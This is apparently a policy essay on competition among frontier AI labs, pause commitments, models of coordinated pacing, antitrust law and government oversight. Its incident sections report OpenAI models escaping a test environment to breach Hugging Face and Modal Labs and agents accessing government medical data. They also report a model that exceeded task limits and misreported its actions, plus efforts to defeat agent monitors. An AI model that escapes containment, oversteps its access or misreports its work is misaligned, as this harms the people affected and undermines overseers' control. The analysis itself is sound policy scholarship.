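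### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level and it couldn't put adequate protections in place first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates version 3.0 to 24 February 2026. This version drops the promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

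Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials hadn't shown that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the protections in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited, for example, a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

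The ambiguity of the thresholds has little to do with competition, since a lab with no rivals would have the same trouble interpreting its tests. The other two reasons depend on rivals much more. A lab without rivals could wait until adequate security existed, and it wouldn't need a government to restrain anyone else. The company was more direct with the press. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

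Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could be bad for safety. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's claim that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument might be right, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because any lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use it to justify never stopping.

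This case fits the race account better than any other here. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thinks that blaming competitive pressure is an oversimplification but isn't wrong, and reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word. Some of them now ask why any other lab should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep it.

Still, Anthropic weakened a promise about the future rather than removing protections it already had. It kept the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse it introduced in May 2025, and added regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. It also slowed down after dropping the promise, delaying a training run by at least six weeks in November 2026. But a company can abandon a voluntary delay more easily than a commitment when a rival gets ahead.

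### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, which is evidence about how careful OpenAI was. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability to attack computer systems. Axios reports that the models also hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs.

Warning signs preceded the breakout. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that in May its AI agents had used an internal software system to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised the same system and caused an outage. OpenAI was still running tests of this kind when the models broke out later that month.

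OpenAI could have missed the chance to act on these signs and stop the tests in time because it was in a hurry, or because it simply didn't see that the earlier events pointed to something worse. A lab with no rivals would still need to measure dangerous abilities, and it could make the same mistake. So the breach shows that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but it is only weak evidence that competition was the reason.

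OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, which suggests that it does sometimes slow down. OpenAI also planned to tighten access to its research systems, monitor its models' written reasoning, and handle incidents through one central process. But pausing after an accident shows much less restraint than pausing beforehand, and OpenAI's problems continued. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a later case in which OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data and the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. Competition might make a lab reluctant to admit such a failure, but many companies without close rivals also keep quiet about embarrassing mistakes.

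### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the limits of an assigned task and one of reporting truthfully what it had done.

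OpenAI's decision not to release the model was commercially costly. As Jackson points out, it came the day before the company's developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The decision shows that labs don't always put speed ahead of safety.

But the formal models predict only that labs set a lower safety bar than they would without competition. Even two bitter rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' race take some precautions. We can't tell from one failed model where OpenAI's bar would be without competition. OpenAI's actual bar was low enough for it to release an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models.

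OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. Businesses won't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did. After a summer of security incidents, another public failure would also have been expensive. When customers can see that a product is unsafe, competition may push labs to be more careful. Pressure from investors may help less. Jackson sees signs that investors are reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which gives labs a reason to avoid accidents but also to say less about them.

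These commercial pressures work less well inside a lab, where no customers can notice a problem. According to OpenAI, the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. The company had protected the systems it sold better than the environment where it tested its most dangerous models.

Shelving a product doesn't necessarily slow the research behind it. OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Its earlier decisions to pause development of some models, which Jackson also credits, are better evidence that it is willing to lose time. Jackson still thinks it reckless to rely on private companies to make these decisions, and expects Google, Meta and SpaceX, which are behind, to have the strongest incentives to ignore safety concerns. That would fit the idea that falling behind makes a lab take more risks, but Jackson doesn't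 cite a case in which these companies acted on those incentives.

Labs deserve credit for only some of the other delayed releases. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Holding the model back was restraint, because Anthropic gave up sales for as long as it did so. The later interruption to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the delay to GPT-5.6 don't show restraint by the labs, because the government imposed them.

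### Rivals testing each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. A lab that cared only about staying ahead would have little reason to let a competitor look for faults in its models. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and has tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents.

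This kind of cooperation does little to reduce a lab's lead, however. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic tested for each other were already public, so neither company had to delay a launch or give away its research methods. Anthropic was more guarded when METR examined how it was speeding up its own research. It said it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition is the obvious explanation, but safety is also a reason to withhold the details, because publishing them could speed up the whole race. Either way, the public has less of the evidence it would need to judge whether Anthropic is moving too fast.

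## Could the labs slow down together without the government?

If the labs could slow down together on their own, there would be less reason to give a government power over them. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two purely selfish firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, and examines when they would keep to a safe pace.

### A race in which each firm can respond

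Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing flat out). Its capability, $A$, is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. The threshold can represent the level of capability that people know how to handle.

While both firms are at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk tends to grow as that firm gets further ahead of safety. Pausing above the threshold doesn't end the danger at once, because the firm's existing models remain too capable until safety catches up.

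Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

$$\pi_1=e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much a firm's own capability raises its profits, and $\beta$ measures how much its rival's capability lowers them. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate $r$.

Suppose the firms start level with each other, exactly at the threshold. If both advance at speed $g$, they stay at the threshold, never face any danger, and see their profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$. For each unit of current profit, this is worth

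$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

If both race forever, their profits grow faster, at $\alpha-\beta$, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in a single number, the effective hazard $\lambda$, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth in the model. Racing then has the value

$$R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}$$

Comparing the two, pacing pays at least as much as racing when

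$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the firms' extra profit growth from racing. Both firms prefer to pace when they would lose more from the danger than they would gain from that growth.

If $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $r=3$, $g=0.5$ and the effective hazard is 0.9, the hazard exceeds the cutoff of $0.5\times1=0.5$, so the firms should prefer pacing. Pacing is worth $1/(3-0.5)=0.4$ and racing $1/(3-1+0.9)\approx0.345$, so each firm is about 16% better off if both pace.

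### Why firms that prefer to pace may still race

A firm can't get the 0.4 by slowing down on its own. If the firms are level and one slows down, its rival moves ahead and creates the same danger as before.

A firm with a small lead has more influence, because it can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up. With the same numbers and a rival 0.1 units of capability behind, the leader gets 0.345 by racing immediately. If it slows down instead, it gets 0.340 if the rival keeps racing after catching up, or 0.370, by the model's formulas, if the rival then slows down too. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

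If the hazard is high enough, a leader will slow down even when its rival never does. The hazard must be higher than the level that makes slowing down together attractive. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but is harmed less by the other's progress. A leader that slows down alone loses growth without reducing the harm from its rival's progress, so it slows down only if the hazard exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, which is 1.0 in the example.

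The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. In an equilibrium here, each firm's strategy depends only on the current state of the race, and neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
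| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1.0 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

In the middle region, a firm that trusts its rival to pace wants to pace too, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where it does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will pace. Each firm can also pace as long as its rival does and threaten to race forever if the rival stops. In this region, that threat is enough to make pacing last, so the firms don't need a regulator to punish cheating. They only need a good reason to believe each other.

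This is the best theoretical case for leaving the labs to restrain themselves, but it depends on several conditions. The firms must believe that the danger is high. Labs that think it is low belong in the top row of the table and will race whatever they promise. Faster safety progress helps by lowering both cutoffs. But if the hazard rises steadily from zero as the leader gets further ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms possibly can.

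The firms also must not be too far above the threshold already. When safety is far behind, waiting for it to catch up means giving up so much growth that the leader keeps racing. The firms also need to know where the threshold is. The model assumes they do, but real labs have no agreed threshold. METR and Anthropic couldn't agree on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

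There are also more than two frontier labs, and any one of them could push the frontier past the threshold for everyone. On the other hand, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. Labs whose leaders also want to avoid killing people would find it easier to sustain pacing.

### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each firm sees immediately when its rival speeds up. But a real lab can use a new model internally for months before outsiders know how good it is. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed lag before a firm's capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger.

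During the lag, a firm can race while its rival still believes that both are pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead that the rival can't take away. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same, the paper's formula gives 0.345 to a firm that cheats and is caught immediately, less than the 0.4 it would get by pacing. If it were never caught, it would get 0.417. So the firms can trust each other only if the lag is no longer than about 0.6 of the model's units of time in this case. Those units don't correspond to months, so we can't use this figure to judge whether real labs are open enough.

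Above the higher cutoff, pacing can last no matter how long the firms take to see what their rivals are doing. Below the lower cutoff, it can't last even if that lag is short. Between the two cutoffs, whether it can last depends on the length of the lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators such as METR in the labs to track models before their release. An evaluator could reassure a lab's rivals by reporting how capable its models are, without revealing how the lab built them. But evaluating one lab reassures only its rivals, so the arrangement would work only if every lab close to the frontier admitted an evaluator.

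### What one lab can do alone

A lab that can't count on its rivals could still slow down by itself. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates what this would achieve when three labs are racing and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. One lab cuts the share of its compute spent on capability research to the level that would be best under a common rule, which is almost nothing. The other two cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three labs made the same cut as the first, the risk would fall to 6%. By slowing down alone, the lab therefore achieves 27% of the gain from a common rule.

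An 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe is still large, but no lab slows down alone because most of the benefit would go to its rivals. By the model's formulas, a lab that did so would arrive about four years after its rivals. Its chance of winning the commercial prize would drop from a third to about 1%, and its expected value would fall by about a fifth, even counting its better chance of survival. Each rival's expected value would roughly double, because the rivals would face less danger and one fewer serious competitor.

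When the cut is smaller, one lab acting alone still achieves about the same fraction of the gain from a joint cut, but that gain is smaller. If one lab goes down to 10% research, the risk falls only to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do. Its rivals also might not slow down in response. In Gan's model, a small cut by one lab can make the others speed up if the prize is small compared with what each lab would be worth without it.

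Anthropic provides a real but much milder case. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

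Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It makes sense that this is much shorter than the six-week delay, since Anthropic's researchers keep working and its rivals haven't stopped anything. The estimate doesn't count what Anthropic might learn or fix in those weeks, and it can't count any effect on the other labs' expectations, which would be the main benefit under Fudenberg and Koh's model. A visible and costly delay is a better reason to trust a competitor than an essay is, but it only helps if the other labs respond.

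Past appeals for everyone to stop are not encouraging. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. That is plausible, but the labs may also have thought the danger was too low to justify a pause, in which case they wouldn't have stopped even if they had fully trusted each other. By 2026 their leaders were saying in public that they were worried, so their refusal in 2023 is weaker evidence of what they would do now.

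### Publishing everything

Labs could remove the incentive to race, without limiting anyone's speed, by sharing their research. Gan considers what would happen if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. All the labs would then work from the same frontier. A lab that did more research would speed up its rivals as much as itself, so it would gain no lead and no better chance at the prize.

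Publication would also remove the hazard externality. When labs share a frontier, each lab's research changes everyone's arrival and danger in the same proportion, so the lab weighs the two as the whole industry would. In the baseline, labs that published everything would spend the same average share of their compute on capability research as they would under a common rule.

Real releases fall short of this. A lab that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, and one that holds back its best ideas again has a private reason to do more research. Labs abroad, which Gan's model leaves out, could also read the findings. The scheme also doesn't make labs publish. Once its rivals have shared everything, a lab that hides one important discovery gains a lead over them, so full publication needs checking as much as a speed limit does.

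Partial openness could therefore be worse than none. A lab that publishes its methods while its rivals keep theirs secret helps those rivals move faster without getting them to slow down in return. Reporting a model's capabilities to an evaluator is a more modest step and carries less of this risk.

### The Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework among themselves. The legislators had led the work on what they call the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that the framework should be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". They also asked the labs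 to keep working together until progress on alignment and safety has clearly overtaken the race for capability.

The legislators say that the framework wouldn't replace state, federal or international action, and that they turned to the labs because AI is probably advancing faster than governments can act.

If hidden progress is what makes pacing fragile, third-party verification is the right thing to ask for. But the one-page statement doesn't specify what the labs should limit, how far they should slow down, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that cheated. Anthropic has set out some requirements for a credible pause. As Felstead recounts, several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the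 pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

Nine days after the legislators' statement, Amodei published his essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed with it the same day. The White House Accord, which their companies signed later that month, sets no limit on speed, so the agreement may not be the change of expectations that Fudenberg and Koh's firms need.

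Within a week of the exchange, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the four leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would give customers less for their money.

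### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that courts accept no justification for them. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to restrict output. Competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products are, on the face of it, restricting output.

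If a court applied the rule of reason instead, the labs would argue that the pause protects the public. Felstead doubts that this would work, because of the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger public health and safety. The Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing otherwise.

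The labs could argue that their case is different because badly engineered buildings mostly hurt the people who use them, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone, including people who never bought anything from a lab. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason. But a lab's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled. If they are wrong, the lab could face years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general that a friendly federal government can't stop.

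The risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) in which a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and stops work on any model that fails. It notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the problem and resume when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares the legal position of three versions:

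- Voluntary pausing: each lab decides for itself, under public pressure. The legal risk is low, because section 1 applies only to agreements.
- A pausing agreement: the labs formally commit to one another to stop. The risk is high, because a court could treat the agreement as a plain restriction of output.
- A mutual auditor: each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work, so the contracts together function much like an agreement among competitors.

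A pause will be more effective if it includes firm commitments, a duty to notify, outside checks and penalties for cheating, because labs will trust it more. But these features also make it legally dangerous, since in court they would all help to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Fudenberg and Koh's kind of pacing might avoid the problem, since each firm can watch its rival and decide for itself. A conspiracy requires an agreement, and two firms that independently copy each other's caution may not have made one. But the firms first have to convince each other that they will pace, and the obvious way to do that is to say so. In their lawsuit, the subscribers allege that an essay and three replies amount to a conspiracy. The suit may well fail, but it shows that plaintiffs can easily use firms' public reassurances as evidence of an agreement.

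Antitrust law could complicate even a promise that OpenAI made years ago. Its charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but that assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent. If the two agreed on terms, a court might see their agreement as a deal to restrict output.

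### The fight over an exemption

Existing law gives the labs limited help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, but it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Labs can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the review often takes months.

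Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman also wants federal safety requirements, but Huamani quotes him as saying that OpenAI doesn't believe it needs to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

The most detailed proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks. It would let companies share information about certain serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce them. The risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, and AI that improves itself in a way that could cause any of these.

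Under the bill, the companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction before starting a joint delay, but they wouldn't need its approval. If anyone sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did had any other purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

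Those conditions may not reassure the labs as much as they want. A pause would often help the leading lab keep its lead, and a rival or customer could argue that this was a substantial part of the pause's purpose. The bill also has gaps from the public's point of view. It sets no maximum length for a delay. It also doesn't require independent verification, and the government would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a pause was about safety.

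Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the bill. Its writers aren't neutral, because they had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. It mainly argues that guidance from the federal agencies couldn't protect labs from private lawsuits or from claims under state law. The subscribers' suit is one such case. It also cites a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about legitimate threats, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. The precedent supports the bill's rules on sharing information better than it supports joint delays, because telling a rival about an attack doesn't keep any product off the market.

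There is some evidence that antitrust law already deters the labs from cooperating. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. All of those companies would benefit from stopping the copying, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain their silence. But the labs have strong commercial reasons to avoid a joint slowdown, and antitrust law would be a convenient excuse for not agreeing to one.

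Some opponents of an exemption think it unnecessary, and others think it dangerous. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes a group of unnamed antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. Several thought the rule of reason could already separate real safety cooperation from collusion. One disagreed, citing the engineers' case, and warned that if judges weighed safety against competition, companies would soon ask them to weigh every other social goal as well. Another pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and didn't say how many there were, so their arguments are useful but don't show how common these views are among antitrust experts.

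Others suspect the companies' motives. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration sees this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts companies are sincere when they request safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

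The two requests are compatible, since a lab could want a binding law and want permission to cooperate until Congress passes one. But the worry about a cartel is reasonable. Labs that agreed to slow down could spend less on research, sell their current models for longer, and keep their lead. A real safety pause would look similar from outside, at least at first, so someone would have to check whether the labs were using the time for safety work and whether they had kept prices and customers out of their agreement. Gan thinks the law should distinguish limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but notes that his model can't show that an exemption would be harmless.

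The sceptics' position also makes guidance a less promising alternative. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, was open to "creative solutions" but stressed that his division would still crack down on unlawful collaboration. Any reassurance would have to come from an administration that has since accused the labs of building barriers to competition.

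Felstead wants a narrow route for safety agreements and opposes any general exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. This would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term, and the labs would no longer be slowing down without the government.

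## What could a government do to coordinate the labs?

A government could simply permit labs to cooperate and let them decide whether to slow down. It could go further by asking for public promises, opening the labs to inspection, blocking unsafe models, limiting how fast labs work, or banning some kinds of AI. In Gan's model, labs race because a head start helps them win the commercial prize and because each lab counts only part of the danger it creates. A measure that changes neither incentive can still make AI safer, but the labs will keep racing.

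### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord covers today's models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

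- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that hears from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on their findings.

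The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord carries no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open whether the four layers will later become law.

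The layers address a real weakness, because an internal safety team can't achieve much if managers ignore it. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reports to independent directors could get a warning past such managers. But the directors could ignore it too, and the public might never find out, because the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

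The accord also sets no limit on speed, and in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race. Its audits might lead labs to put more effort into safety. But if every lab raised safety research from 5% of its compute to 10%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 67.5%. Even raising it to 25% would lower the probability only to 53.6%. By the model's formulas, that figure would be about 46% if the labs didn't respond by racing faster.

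A 21-point drop would still be well worth having, but the accord doesn't call for anything close to five times as much safety research. But Gan's model leaves out direct effects the controls might have, such as catching an AI as it tries to break out of a test, so it is more informative about the accord's effect on speed than on safety.

The federal government had already taken two other steps that do not slow the race. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before their public release. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, an earlier version would have required 90 days. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the leading companies met officials at the White House in August and came away with a further voluntary framework. If every lab gives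 the government 30 days with a finished model, the lab that finishes first can still release first. Labs can also use their new models in their own research during that time.

### State laws and liability

The rules in California, New York and Illinois go further than the accord in that they are law. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results. Developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards describing the abilities and risks of particular models. Amodei counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which Anthropic supported when it was less clear what the dangers would be.

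These laws give the public, customers and legislators a record they can use against a careless lab. That might discourage carelessness, but it doesn't directly change the reward for winning the race. Each lab also writes its own safety framework, so it can write a weak one and still comply. And rivals would need to know about the stronger models a lab may be using internally before trusting it to slow down, but they can learn little about those models from a system card released with a finished product.

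Congress could also override, or "preempt", the state laws. OpenAI published a proposal for federal legislation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the proposal for specifying preemption much more fully than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessors that the new system would need. If Congress passed the proposal as written, the state rules could disappear before a working replacement existed.

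Anthropic wants Congress to leave state law alone unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Even then, it wants Congress to override state law only on the functions those rules cover. In November Amodei added that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls liability a vital tool but doesn't think it is enough on its own.

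Liability is the only existing tool aimed at the danger that labs leave out of their calculations. In Gan's model, even a perfect liability law would leave the probability of catastrophe at 33%. Real liability would achieve much less, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after the worst kind of catastrophe there might be no courts and nobody left to sue.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a global turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Act also applies to American labs if they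 offer their models in Europe.

A fine on that scale gives labs a strong reason to follow the rules, but the rules don't set a pace for research. Labs may also be able to avoid them. The Act requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on one definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. It also hasn't said whether it reported its agents' breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office.

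The Act may not cover research. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, Europe can punish a lab for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of one during development. This question may be tested soon, as Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

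### Testing with the power to block a model

Amodei wants the US government to be able to block dangerous models too. In his June 2026 essay, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which are essential to the modern economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed. The Federal Aviation Administration makes manufacturers test their aircraft and can ground unsafe ones. Amodei proposes regulating AI in a similar way, but adds that the most powerful systems may one day be more like nuclear material and need stricter rules.

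Anthropic (2026) turned this idea into a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers that train models using more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes any of these worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

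Each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's account of the risks.

Anthropic is less definite about who could block a model. It offers policymakers a range of options, including an agency that could step in when it found one of four violations:

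- The company hasn't completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do a proper job.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court first or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

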